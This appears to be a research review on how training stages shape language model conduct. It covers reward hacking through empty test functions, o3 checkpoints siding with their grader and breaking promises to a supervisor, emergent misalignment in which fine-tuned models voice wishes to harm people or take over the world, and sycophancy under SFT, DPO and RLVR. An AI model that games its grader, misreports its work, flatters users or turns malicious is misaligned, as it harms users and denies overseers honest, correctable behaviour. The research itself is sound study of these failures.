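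The habit grew because of a reward, without anyone setting out to collect examples about goblins, which supports those who stress optimisation. Those who stress data can reply that by GPT-5.5 the habit was visible in the demonstrations, where developers could search for it and filter it out. Both are right, but about different stages, because once developers reuse responses that a reward has shaped, the training data contains the effects of that reward.

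OpenAI's evidence can't show how much the reward and the reused responses each contributed to GPT-5.5's behaviour, because the company did not report retraining a model with only one of them removed. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so both may have affected it. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data for later training, but making both changes together would not separate their effects either.

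### The same habit without a reward

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) used supervised fine-tuning alone to teach models to mention goblins. They had a language model answer ordinary requests and always include the word "Goblin", then fine-tuned small Qwen and Llama models on the answers. They used a single system prompt throughout each model's training. The Llama model trained with "You are a helpful assistant" mentioned goblins in 60% of its responses under that prompt and 51% under others. The habit can therefore form and spread to other prompts without a reward.

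How far a new behaviour spread beyond its training prompt depended on the prompt. Zhao and colleagues trained 120 models, covering two starting models, 15 prompts and four behaviours, and compared the models' internal activations under each prompt with those under no system prompt. The more the activations differed before training, the more the new behaviour tended to stay confined to its training prompt. This correlation averaged 0.72 for the Qwen model and 0.59 for the Llama model.

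The order of training stages can also affect how far a behaviour spreads, even when the stages teach unrelated things. In one test, the researchers taught models sycophancy under particular system prompts, and the behaviour was on average 20.7 percentage points more common under the prompt used in training than under others. When the models had first learned to mention goblins with no system prompt, this difference fell to 7.4 points. This effect might help to explain why OpenAI's models mentioned goblins even without the Nerdy prompt, but nobody outside the company can check that without its training history.

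Zhao and colleagues also limited the spread of goblin mentions to other prompts. They added a KL penalty to the loss that discouraged changes to the model's responses when there was no system prompt. The Llama model then mentioned goblins in 64% of responses under the training prompt but only 6% under others. Mixing the original model's own responses into the training data gave almost the same result, 65% and 5%, so in this case changing the data worked as well as changing the loss.

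They then used a similar penalty in reinforcement learning, training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on programming problems using a grader with a known flaw. The grader ran a test function that the model could write itself, so an empty test function could earn full marks.

| Training | Correct solutions (%) | Cheating under the training prompt (%) | Cheating under a prompt that forbids it (%) |
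|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GRPO | 45.4 | 49.8 | 53.6 |
| GRPO with an ordinary KL penalty | 40.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GRPO with the penalty only where there is no system prompt | 44.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

All three training runs used the same programming problems, grader and starting model. One term in the objective determined whether the model cheated about half the time or almost never. The differences in accuracy were small compared with the variation between repeated runs, so ranking the methods by benchmark scores would not have revealed the most important difference between them, which was how often the model cheated.

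This is strong evidence that the details of an algorithm can change conduct. But the cheating also depended on a flawed grader, and repairing the grader would probably have prevented it too. Zhao and colleagues suggest that their penalty works by making the model less likely to try the exploit, so the reward has little to reinforce. If so, the model might still discover the exploit in a longer run.

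### Training o3 to please its grader

A model that tries to please its grader and one that tries to serve its users behave alike as long as the grader rewards what users want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) told the two apart in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by inventing disagreements between the grader and users. This Apollo Research and OpenAI study tested o3, and vigji tried to replicate it with Olmo 3.

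Some of the disagreements were about trivial matters, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, according to which the grader preferred double quotation marks and users preferred single ones. A second copy learned the reverse. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the shares of programs in which the first and second copies mostly used double quotation marks. The measure is the difference in log-odds:

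$$\Delta = \log\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \log\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}$$

A positive value means the model sides with the grader. The researchers had first tried documents describing only one party's preferences, but models tended to infer that other parties wanted the same thing. Describing two opposed preferences removed that ambiguity.

Researchers tested which of four parties a model sided with, using four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run for o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The parties were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, an invented European law. On average over 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against each of the other three. The gaps between those three changed much less. The trend was clear in two of the four main tests and mixed in the other two.

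The same method also changed how honest the models were. In one test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its task. The documents said either that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or the opposite. A late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time in the first case and 9% in the second, while an early checkpoint did so 40% and 24% of the time. The difference in log-odds between the two cases was about 4.2 for the late checkpoint and 0.7 for the early one. A test in which models could falsify reports gave a similar pattern.

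The researchers matched the two sides' documents in length, number and tone, and used the same kind of documents at every checkpoint, so the comparison between checkpoints is fairly reliable. It is less certain that reinforcement learning caused the trend, because all the checkpoints came from one run and the later ones were also more capable. A more capable model might recall the documents better, which would magnify any existing preference for the grader. Højmark and colleagues examined this and other explanations and found none adequate, but they had no second run with a different reward or different tasks.

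The researchers also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on programming tasks with tests the models could tamper with. For one style choice, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model. These comparisons are closer to a test of cause and effect, since each model had a counterpart without this training. However, the training rewarded cheating, which makes it a more extreme case than ordinary reinforcement learning.

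The documents were training data, and the models learned from them without any reward. The documents changed promise-breaking by 78 percentage points at the late checkpoint but only 16 at the early one, so their effect depended on how much reinforcement learning had come before.

### Broad misalignment from narrow examples

Fine-tuning on a small dataset can also change a model's conduct unexpectedly. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then sometimes gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, such as saying it was willing to harm people or wanted to take over the world, which they called emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the original rate depended heavily on the questions. It was 20% for eight questions that Betley's team had picked for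 interesting behaviour, but 6% for 48 chosen in advance.

Betley and colleagues did not see this misalignment in models fine-tuned on secure code, so fine-tuning on programming alone did not explain it. Presenting the insecure code as educational material also removed most of the effect, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). Similar code had very different effects depending on the apparent purpose of the request, so a developer who looked only at the responses could easily miss the difference. However, a later study of open models found that the educational version still caused some misalignment.

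Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect with bad advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. They generated 6,000 requests for each subject, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on either kind of wrong answer but not after training on correct ones. When a user needed money quickly, one copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. The data caused the change, because the base model and the training method were the same.

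Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning could cause broad misalignment, as fine-tuning on demonstrations had. They trained o3-mini with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. A single score contains far less information than a written answer, so they suspect that both methods activate something already present in the model. An internal feature they found in GPT-4o, associated with toxic characters, supports this. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned models behave better.

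Versions of GPT-4o with and without previous safety training became about equally misaligned after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), but under reinforcement learning, a version of o3-mini without safety training became much more misaligned than the standard version. This fits the way the methods work, because SFT provides the bad answers, whereas reinforcement learning can only reinforce answers that the model itself produces.

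Schreiber and Goldstein show that the data alone do not determine the result. They repeated the insecure-code experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models, using secure code as the control. GPT-4o became misaligned again. Only two of the open models, with 235 billion and 671 billion parameters, became misaligned with both random seeds, and three others did so with only one seed.

The same examples of insecure code also clearly led to quite different conduct depending on the learning rate and how long the model trained on them. In the runs that led to misalignment, the models had on average learned 93% of the insecure coding habit by the last checkpoint that showed no significant signs of misalignment, though the test may have missed small effects at the earlier checkpoints. With GPT-4o, cutting the learning rate to 3% of its usual value removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the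 coding habit.

Smaller models can also become misaligned when trained on different examples. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on harmful responses from three subjects and four types of task, such as giving advice and summarising. Misalignment spread more readily to other subjects than to other types of task, so a model that had learned to give bad medical advice was more likely to give bad financial advice than to write a harmful medical summary.

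Both teams that tried to reverse the misalignment found it easy. Wang and colleagues needed only 200 harmless examples to completely suppress the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. Askin and colleagues found that good examples from almost any combination of subject and task reduced misalignment to nearly zero. If this holds for released assistants, a small dataset used late in training could affect behaviour more than a much larger one used earlier.

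Askin and colleagues also separated the training text from the signal used to judge it. They used a misaligned model as the teacher and trained a well-behaved student on harmless prompts. In one set-up, the student wrote its own responses and the teacher only supplied the probability it would have given each token. The student still became misaligned, and more strongly than when it imitated the teacher's written responses through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). When the text changed but the teacher stayed the same, the degree of misalignment in the student changed. But the teacher determined which subjects and tasks were most affected, so inspecting the text alone would not have revealed where the misalignment would appear.

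## Which training stage makes models sycophantic

Researchers usually attribute sycophancy to preference training, and OpenAI's account of its 2025 GPT-4o update also suggested this cause. Some open models come with a checkpoint from every training stage, so researchers can test this explanation. Two studies from 2026 tested the same checkpoints and reached different conclusions. In August, Blank, Ying and colleagues argued in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* that DPO can make a model much more sycophantic even if nothing in the preference data looks sycophantic. In November, Yang, Zehr and colleagues attributed most sycophancy to pretraining and SFT in *Don't Blame The Preferences*.

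### The two sets of measurements

Blank and colleagues used 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The model answers, the user objects, and the model answers again. The main results average over 11 objections, such as "Are you sure?", none of which suggests a different answer. All 49 models in the study had answered these questions correctly at first, so any changed answer is wrong.

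Yang and colleagues ran three existing benchmarks. In SycEval, the model answers 500 mathematics problems from GSM8K and 500 medical questions, and each correct answer is met with an argument for a wrong one. In the opinion benchmark, the model reads a description of a user, including the user's view, and then chooses a side. ELEPHANT scores the model's replies to people with personal problems, for example on whether the reply validates the person's feelings or avoids direct advice.

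The table shows the percentage of sycophantic responses. The MMLU rows come from Blank and colleagues' study and the others from Yang and colleagues'.

| Test | Olmo 3 7B, SFT | Olmo 3 7B, DPO | Olmo 3 7B, RLVR | Tülu 3 8B, SFT | Tülu 3 8B, DPO | Tülu 3 8B, RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, no other answer named | 12.5 | 31.6 | 33.0 | 11.4 | 7.0 | 5.3 |
| MMLU, wrong answer named | 97.5 | 96.7 | 94.5 | 71.4 | 61.2 | 65.7 |
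| SycEval | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Yang and colleagues also tested SmolLM3. Across the three models and three benchmarks, the SFT checkpoint always scored at least 92% as high as the preference-trained checkpoint. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. On Blank and colleagues' main test, by contrast, DPO raised Olmo 3's rate by 19 points.

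The studies agree that Tülu 3's official DPO stage made its factual answers less sycophantic, by 4.4 points on MMLU and 5.8 on SycEval. DPO therefore doesn't always make a model more sycophantic.

### Objections with and without a named answer

Every SycEval rebuttal names a wrong answer, and some add an invented justification or citation. Half of the rebuttals appear before the question, as a note telling the model what the answer is. Blank and colleagues also tried six objections that named a wrong answer, and Olmo 3 gave in to them almost every time, both before and after DPO. Both studies found that DPO changed Olmo 3's factual sycophancy very little when the user named an answer. The large rise appeared only when the user objected without naming one.

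DPO made Olmo 3 give in more often to 10 of the 11 objections, so the rise did not depend on one unusual objection. Olmo 3 never gave in to the other objection at either stage. The average rate does depend on how the objections are worded, since the SFT checkpoint's rate ranged from 0% to 65% across objections.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, help to explain why wording matters so much. They separate how firmly a model holds an answer from how far a user's claim moves it. Let $p_0$ be the model's probabilities before the claim and $p$ its probabilities afterwards. The effect of the claim, which they call the push, is

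$$\text{push} = \log \frac{p_0(\text{own answer})}{p_0(\text{named answer})} - \log \frac{p(\text{own answer})}{p(\text{named answer})}$$

Suppose a model assigns Paris 20 times the probability of Lyon, a lead of about 3 in log-odds. If pressure from the user shifts the log-odds towards Lyon by 2, the model still answers Paris, but a shift of 4 changes its answer to Lyon. A model with a larger lead therefore changes its answer less often under the same pressure. This affects the comparison between the two studies because Blank and colleagues' questions were easy enough for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, so models probably had large leads on them.

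Across 13 checkpoints from five model lineages, Yao and colleagues found two behaviours that arise at different training stages. When the prompt included a claim before the question, even base models shifted their answers towards it, and they shifted further if the claim came from a professor than from a stranger described as unreliable. Post-training mostly preserved this ranking of sources. When the user objected after the model had answered, without naming an alternative, the three base models they could test mostly kept their answers. Every post-trained checkpoint gave in more often than its base model.

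Models already had that habit after SFT. In Tülu 3, the SFT checkpoint gave in most often and DPO reduced the rate, as in the other two studies, while in Olmo 2 the rate rose at every stage. Naming an answer had a much stronger effect. Depending on the post-trained model, saying "I think the answer is X" in a second turn changed between 61% and 100% of correct answers, compared with between 12% and 52% when the same sentence came before the question.

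### Starting rates, ratios and averages

Expressing the SFT checkpoint's score as a percentage of the score after preference training is a poor way to compare tests with different starting rates. If the score rises from 80% to 87%, the ratio is 92%, but if it rises by the same seven points from 5% to 12%, the ratio is only 42%. If the SFT checkpoint already scores 80%, the ratio can't fall below 80%, whatever preference training does.

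On the opinion benchmark, 50% is neutral, so only agreement above 50% indicates sycophancy. Olmo 3's SFT checkpoint had 68% of the final model's excess agreement, compared with 85% if calculated from the raw scores.

Changes in log-odds allow a fairer comparison than percentage-point changes when rates are near 0% or 100%. DPO added 1.17 to the log-odds of Olmo 3 yielding on MMLU when no answer was named, but only 0.14 on SycEval, so high starting rates alone don't explain the disagreement. High starting rates do make it harder to see that SFT and DPO had similar effects on Tülu 3's agreement with users' opinions. SFT added 12.7 points and DPO 7.2, but the changes in log-odds were almost equal, at 0.77 and 0.72.

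Averages also hide some of DPO's effects. When Olmo 3 advised people whom a Reddit community had judged to be in the wrong, DPO raised the share of replies that validated their feelings from 74.0% to 87.6%. The share that avoided direct guidance rose from 65.8% to 83.9%, while the share that accepted the person's framing fell from 87.7% to 70.5%. Of these three measures, only validation counts towards the ELEPHANT average in the table, which also includes three measures that changed less.

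SFT still had the largest effect on ELEPHANT scores. It raised the share of Olmo 3's replies that validated the user's feelings from 26.4% to 83.9% on general advice questions. Many of the base model's replies were incoherent, but the share still rose by 37 points when Yang and colleagues counted only the base model's coherent replies. Their emphasis on SFT is well supported for this kind of sycophancy.

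The studies differ more over the effect of RLVR, which came after DPO. On MMLU, RLVR barely changed Olmo 3's behaviour. The sycophancy rate rose by 4.1 points on SycEval, entirely because of the mathematics problems, and by 11.7 points on the opinion benchmark. In log-odds, the rise on the opinion benchmark was 1.16, which is almost the same as DPO's effect in Blank and colleagues' main test and about two thirds of the total change since the base model.

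This result fits the title of *Don't Blame The Preferences*, since RLVR is not preference training, but it counts against the broader claim that SFT largely determines how sycophantic a model will be. Neither study tested what in the RLVR stage caused the rise. Part of the rise on SycEval could come from a change in which questions are counted, because the benchmark only tests a model on problems it first answers correctly. A model that has improved at mathematics may be tested on harder problems, where it changes its correct answers more readily.

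### Yielding before post-training

Some of this behaviour begins before SFT. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested 741 checkpoints from 30 model lineages. They showed each model a short moral story and a verdict it had supposedly given, then had the user disagree. To find the effect of the disagreement, they took how often the model changed its verdict and subtracted how often it did so after a neutral remark.

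In Olmo 3 7B, this effect rose from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 steps of the last part of pretraining, when the developers added instruction data. In Apertus, another open model, it stayed low until SFT. Across 29 lineages, the effect changed by a median of 11 points between base model and release, rising in some and falling in others. Post-training slightly lowered the effect in Olmo 3 Instruct, but Blank and colleagues found that the same model yielded more on MMLU after DPO. A moral verdict that researchers wrote for the model may be easier to abandon than a factual answer of its own.

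The stages differed more clearly in which questions made a model yield to pressure. Huang and Cai tried to predict these questions for each released model from its earlier checkpoints. For Tülu 3 8B, their baseline prediction used another model's answers without pressure. Adding that model's responses to pressure removed 85% of the remaining error when the model was Tülu 3's own DPO checkpoint, but only 19% when it was a different model trained from the same base. Two models can therefore yield equally often but on different questions, and post-training largely determines which questions those are.

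### Experiments with different teacher models

Comparing checkpoints can show when a behaviour changed but not why, because each stage changes both the data and the training method. Blank and colleagues went further by training their own models from Olmo 3's SFT checkpoint with different preference data and objectives.

Olmo 3's delta learning pairs come from two teacher models, Qwen3-32B for the chosen responses and Qwen3-0.6B for the rejected ones, which yielded 13.6% and 0.6% of the time on MMLU when no answer was named. With one teacher on each side, DPO's implicit reward for a response is the log of the ratio between the two teachers' probabilities. If they yield at rates $s_C$ and $s_R$, this suggests predicting the student's sycophancy from

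$$\log \frac{s_C}{s_R}$$

The prediction also assumes that what the student learns about the teachers from ordinary prompts carries over to conversations in which a user objects. The pairs contain almost no such conversations.

Across DPO runs with 15 teacher pairs, this quantity explained 76% of the variation in the students' sycophancy (R² = 0.76). The table shows other experiments with the same starting model, in which sycophancy was measured using objections that named no answer.

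| Preference data | Training method | Yielding (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT checkpoint) | – | 12.5 |
| Full set | DPO | 31.6 |
| Full set, chosen responses only | SFT | 21.3 |
| Full set | Six other contrastive methods | 32.4 to 44.5 |
| Only pairs that GPT-4.1 judged | DPO | 21.1 |
| Qwen3-32B chosen, Qwen3-0.6B rejected | DPO | 38.1 |
| Same pairs with the labels reversed | DPO | 0.6 |

(The paper's main text gives 35% instead of 38.1% for the original labels.)

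Reversing the labels is the strongest evidence that the contrast between teachers caused the change. The prompts, responses and algorithm stayed the same, but yielding almost disappeared. Training on the reversed pairs also cut the model's MMLU accuracy from 56% to 39%, partly because it often failed to state an answer in time. The model still gave in 82% of the time when the user named a wrong answer.

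It is less clear that the student learned the teachers' sycophancy in particular. Six of the listed runs involve Qwen3-0.6B, which hardly ever yields and is also the weakest of the Qwen models. For the ten other runs in the paper's results, the same calculation gives an R² of only about 0.18, though their ratios vary much less.

One of those runs contradicts the prediction. Qwen3-14B yields slightly less often than Qwen3-4B (5.3% against 6.7%), so choosing its responses over the smaller model's should have made the student a little less sycophantic, but the student's rate nearly doubled to 24.5%. Something else that distinguishes larger models from smaller ones may have contributed. Results from a pair of Olmo 2 models support the original explanation. The smaller Olmo model yields more often, and choosing its responses raised the student's rate to 17.9%, while choosing the larger model's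 left it at 11.9%.

In the experiments, the full rise required both a particular kind of data and a contrastive objective, which learns from chosen and rejected responses together. SFT on the chosen responses produced less than half the rise, as did DPO on pairs that GPT-4.1 had selected from many models' responses. Six other contrastive methods, including KTO and SimPO, produced at least as much sycophancy as DPO. The highest figure is unreliable because that model often gave no clear answer, but ORPO reached 44.1% without this problem.

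Changing the data had a larger effect than switching between contrastive methods. With DPO alone, the student's results ranged from 0.2% to 38.1% depending on the choice of teachers. The seven contrastive methods trained on the full set differed by about 13 points.

The result also held for a different starting model. Blank and colleagues took Tülu 3's SFT checkpoint and its preference prompts, but used the two Qwen models to write new responses. DPO then raised yielding from 11.4% to 27.0%, whereas Tülu 3's official DPO stage had lowered it to 7.0%. This difference in responses explains how the same algorithm can make one model more sycophantic and another less so. However, when the user named a wrong answer, training on the new pairs lowered yielding from 71.4% to 59.7%, so the pairs did not make the model more agreeable in general.

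### A trait that the data do not visibly contain

A developer reading Olmo 3's preference pairs would probably not have noticed the problem. Only 4% of the pairs contain more than one turn, and Blank and colleagues found just 11 in which the user made a factual correction. A judge model detected agreement with the user's view in 5.9% of chosen responses and 6.4% of rejected ones. When exactly one of the two responses endorsed a false belief, it was the chosen one only 10.6% of the time. Under Shapira and colleagues' theory of RLHF, the student would have become less sycophantic, not more, if it had learned from visible agreement.

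To filter the training data, Blank and colleagues computed how DPO had changed the model's activations during the test conversations, then looked for training pairs whose chosen and rejected responses differed in a similar way. Removing up to 60,000 of the 260,000 pairs did not reduce sycophancy, although the same technique had reduced a different unwanted behaviour by 63% in earlier work.

They also tried to find the most sycophantic pairs using logit-linear selection. This method favours pairs in which telling the model to yield to social pressure would make the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. Training on the top 25,000 delta learning pairs produced at most three points more sycophancy than training on a random 25,000.

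The rise depended instead on the number of pairs. Random samples of 10,000, 50,000 and 75,000 delta learning pairs gave rates of 14.3%, 27.3% and 31.1%, so 75,000 were enough to match the official model's rate. If the signal is spread this evenly, removing 60,000 pairs leaves far more than are needed to produce the rise. A filter could also fail because its criterion is wrong, but the random-sample results make an even spread more likely.

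Other studies have found that traits can pass between models through seemingly unrelated data, which researchers call subliminal learning. The effect often requires closely related models. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), a preference for cats, dogs or tigers hidden in number sequences did not pass between Olmo and Qwen models in either direction. Preference pairs seem able to pass traits between a wider range of models. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) used a small Olmo 2 model to select 25,000 pairs from an older Tülu dataset. DPO on those pairs made five models more sycophantic, including four unrelated to the selecting model. Ordinary responses may contain differences in style or content that any capable model can learn, while number sequences probably do not.

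A model's traits can reach a student through scores as well as through contrastive pairs. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) showed that a student trained with GRPO can pick up a trait from the judge model that scores it. They did not detect the effect when the judge was built on a different model from the student, so it may occur only in limited cases.

Developers may be able to fix the problem without changing the data. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, added a penalty to DPO in the setting that Blank and colleagues had studied. The penalty discourages the model from relying on its internal representation of sycophancy when it favours the chosen response over the rejected one. With the same preference pairs, this reduced sycophancy in models with 7 to 32 billion parameters while preserving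 their general abilities. The data's effect on behaviour therefore depends on what the training objective allows the model to learn from them.

### Scoring datasets by their activations

Yang and colleagues also looked for the source of sycophancy in the training data. They compared a model's internal activations when it agreed with the user and when it disagreed, using 450 questions from the opinion benchmark. The average difference gave a direction that they associated with sycophancy. They then measured how strongly the responses in each training dataset activated this direction, with zero set to the average for all the training data they sampled.

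SFT and preference data had similar average scores: 0.052 and 0.066 for Olmo 3, 0.014 and 0.001 for Tülu 3, and 0.025 for both in SmolLM3. But SFT used 7 to 43 times as many examples, counting repeated passes, and the four highest-scoring datasets in every family were for SFT. Yang and colleagues concluded that models probably get most of their exposure to sycophancy during SFT.

This evidence is correlational, as they acknowledge, and the scores may not measure sycophancy. The highest-scoring datasets for both Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 consist of mathematics word problems. A typical problem is to calculate the weight of cows owned by a farmer called Mr. Johnson, and the response just works out the answer. The direction may instead be detecting named characters or a cheerful tone.

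Adding the direction to a model's activations should make the model more sycophantic. It did for SmolLM3 and Tülu 3, whose sycophancy scores from a judge model rose by more than 20 points out of 100. For Olmo 3, the model on which the two studies disagree most, the score rose by only 0.8 at the layer used to rate the datasets, well within the margin of error. Yang and colleagues also ranked Tülu 3's datasets twice, once with the final model and once with the base model, and the two rankings were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.18).

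The scores also do not predict the results of Blank and colleagues' experiments. Olmo 3's delta learning pairs scored 0.069 and its GPT-judged pairs 0.061, a difference within the margin of error, yet the delta learning pairs raised yielding about three times as much. The gap between the chosen and rejected responses' scores, which should be more informative for DPO than the average, was nearly the same for Olmo 3 (0.020) and Tülu 3 (0.021), yet DPO made one model more sycophantic on factual questions and the other less.

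The number of examples in a training stage is also an imperfect measure of its influence. Fine-tuning on six thousand examples of insecure code was enough to make GPT-4o broadly misaligned, so a stage with 17 times as much data does not necessarily have 17 times the influence.

Even if SFT data make models sycophantic, preference training may be the original cause. Yang and colleagues point out that frontier models wrote much of the SFT data, and those models had already been through preference training. An open model could pick up habits from their responses the way GPT-5.5 may have picked up goblins.

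### An experiment that would separate the stages

Blank and colleagues varied the preference data while keeping the SFT checkpoint fixed. Neither study varied the SFT data while keeping the preference data fixed, which is needed to test Yang and colleagues' explanation. A better experiment would train one base model on every combination of two SFT datasets and two preference datasets. The SFT datasets would use the same prompts, but one would have responses from a model that yields often and the other from a model that rarely does. One preference dataset would pair teachers that differ greatly in how often they yield, and the other would pair teachers that yield equally often. The quality gap between the teachers would have to be the same in both preference datasets, since the Qwen results don't show whether sycophancy or general quality is responsible.

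All four models would then answer the same questions, followed by objections that do or do not name an answer, and complete the opinion and advice benchmarks. If SFT largely determines sycophancy, the two SFT datasets should produce clearly different models whichever preference pairs follow. If preference training can override SFT, the choice of preference dataset should make a larger difference than the choice of SFT dataset. The answer may well vary by test, with SFT mattering more for validation in advice and preference pairs mattering more for objections that name no answer. Testing each model again after the same RLVR stage would show whether the rise in Olmo 3's agreement with opinions depends on the earlier training.

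A test that requires no further training could use existing checkpoints. SmolLM3's preference data include pairs from the same two Qwen models, written for its reasoning mode, yet its SycEval score fell from 53.4% to 48.0% after preference training. Yang and colleagues ran that benchmark with reasoning turned off and always named a wrong answer, so they could have missed the effect. Testing both SmolLM3 checkpoints on the 11 objections from Blank and colleagues, with reasoning on and off, would show whether the transfer also occurred in a model that neither team had trained.

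## Whether supervised fine-tuning can match reinforcement learning given the right data

Comparing checkpoints shows what each training stage changed, but not whether supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on better data could have produced the same model as reinforcement learning (RL). Many researchers have assumed it could not. Their slogan, "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes", means that SFT teaches a model to reproduce its training examples, while RL teaches skills that carry over to new tasks. By late 2026, researchers had built supervised datasets that matched RL on tests of generalization, although the best of those datasets came from a model already trained with RL.

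### Where the slogan came from

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on two tasks. In a card game, the model had to combine the values of four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model gave directions such as "north" during training and had to use "left" and "right" in the test. The prompt always stated the current rules. The SFT and RL runs started from the same checkpoint, which had already been through some SFT, and used equal compute.

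In the text version of the card game, success under the new rule rose from 11.5% to 15.0% with RL and fell to 3.4% with SFT. In navigation, the share of correct steps rose from 80.8% to 91.8% with RL and fell to 1.3% with SFT. But RL depended on earlier SFT. When Chu and colleagues applied RL directly to the original model, every run failed because the checker could not score the model's rambling responses. RL also depended on letting the model revise its answers after feedback. Under the new card rule, RL raised success by 0.5 percentage points with one attempt and 6.0 with ten.

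Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, used a more realistic task. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 47,000 mathematics problems, either with GRPO or with SFT on correct solutions by the larger Qwen3-32B. The average mathematics score rose from 27.7 to 53.8 with RL and to 49.8 with SFT. On four tests that need little reasoning, however, the average rose from 45.7 to 53.2 with RL and fell to 21.1 with SFT. On one of these, the instruction-following test IFEval, the SFT model's score dropped from 69.2 to 42.3.

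SFT did help with other kinds of reasoning. On tests of science, coding, planning and medicine, it raised the average from 30.2 to 45.3, while RL raised it to 51.0. (The paper gives RL's average as 60.0, but the four scores it reports average 51.0.) Some of the damage SFT did elsewhere may have been to the form of the answers. When Huan and colleagues asked for a resignation email, the SFT model scattered words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" through it, as if it were working on a mathematics problem.

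### Prompts that never change

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) reproduced Chu and colleagues' result in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* and looked for its cause. They used the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. After SFT, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 98% of Sokoban puzzles when the prompt used the usual names for the moves, but none when the prompt used new names, such as 1 for up.

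The researchers then built a fake test in which the prompt asked for numbers but the checker accepted only the original words. The model succeeded 93% of the time, because it had learned the puzzle but was ignoring the part of the prompt that had never varied in training. Giving the moves random names in each training example fixed this, and success with unfamiliar names rose to between 84% and 92%. Adding worked reasoning raised it further, to between 97% and 100%, compared with 55% to 76% for RL. SFT with both changes also did better on the harder puzzles and in almost every version of the card game.

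The comparison gives SFT an advantage, because the RL runs apparently did not have varied prompts. SFT with worked reasoning but no varied prompts reached only 22% with the most arbitrary names, against RL's 55%. The worked reasoning also came from a Qwen model that Lin and colleagues had trained with RL on the same tasks.

### Matching the number of responses

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* that such comparisons usually give SFT much less data. RL learns from several responses to each problem, some right and some wrong, while SFT often sees a single correct one. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 17,391 mathematics problems, with eight rollouts per problem, and then trained other copies with SFT on different sets of responses to the same problems. The table shows the average score over 12 tests of general reasoning outside mathematics.

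| Training | Source of the responses | Responses | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 33.8 |
| GRPO | The model in training | about 138,000 | 43.8 |
| SFT | Qwen3-14B | 15,607 | 34.9 |
| SFT | The GRPO-trained model | 14,512 | 38.7 |
| SFT | Qwen3-14B | about 138,000 | 36.7 |
| SFT | The GRPO-trained model | about 138,000 | 43.7 |
| SFT | 90% GRPO-trained model, 10% Qwen3-14B | about 138,000 | 44.4 |

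With one correct response per problem, SFT roughly matched RL in mathematics but did worse elsewhere. The researchers then included as many correct responses to each problem as RL had produced during training, about 39,000 in all, and SFT came close to RL. SFT matched RL when they also added about 98,000 responses with wrong final answers.

Responses with wrong answers still help, perhaps because most of their reasoning is sound. A Qwen model that judged a sample of them rated the reasoning as correct or mostly correct in 91% of cases, and an older Qwen model did so in 82%. Replacing about 10,000 wrong responses with new correct ones barely changed the average score, which was 43.4 instead of 43.7. Variety mattered more than compute, since repeating a smaller set of responses until the compute matched gave lower scores.

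The mixture's lead of 0.6 points over RL is too small to show that it is better. Each average has a standard error of about 0.4, which gives the difference a standard error of about 0.6. Hou and colleagues also trained each model only once and chose the best of several mixtures by its test score. When they started from Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture was half and half, and it scored about the same as RL (42.6 against 42.5).

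The averages also depend heavily on a few tests. Two related tests, MMLU-Pro and MMLU-Pro+, account for about three quarters of the gap between RL and SFT when the SFT data is one response per problem from the RL-trained model. After SFT on one Qwen3-14B response per problem, the model scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro. Random guessing would score about 10%, since questions have up to ten options, so the model was probably failing to give its answers in the expected format. Part of the gap in general reasoning may therefore come from differences in format.

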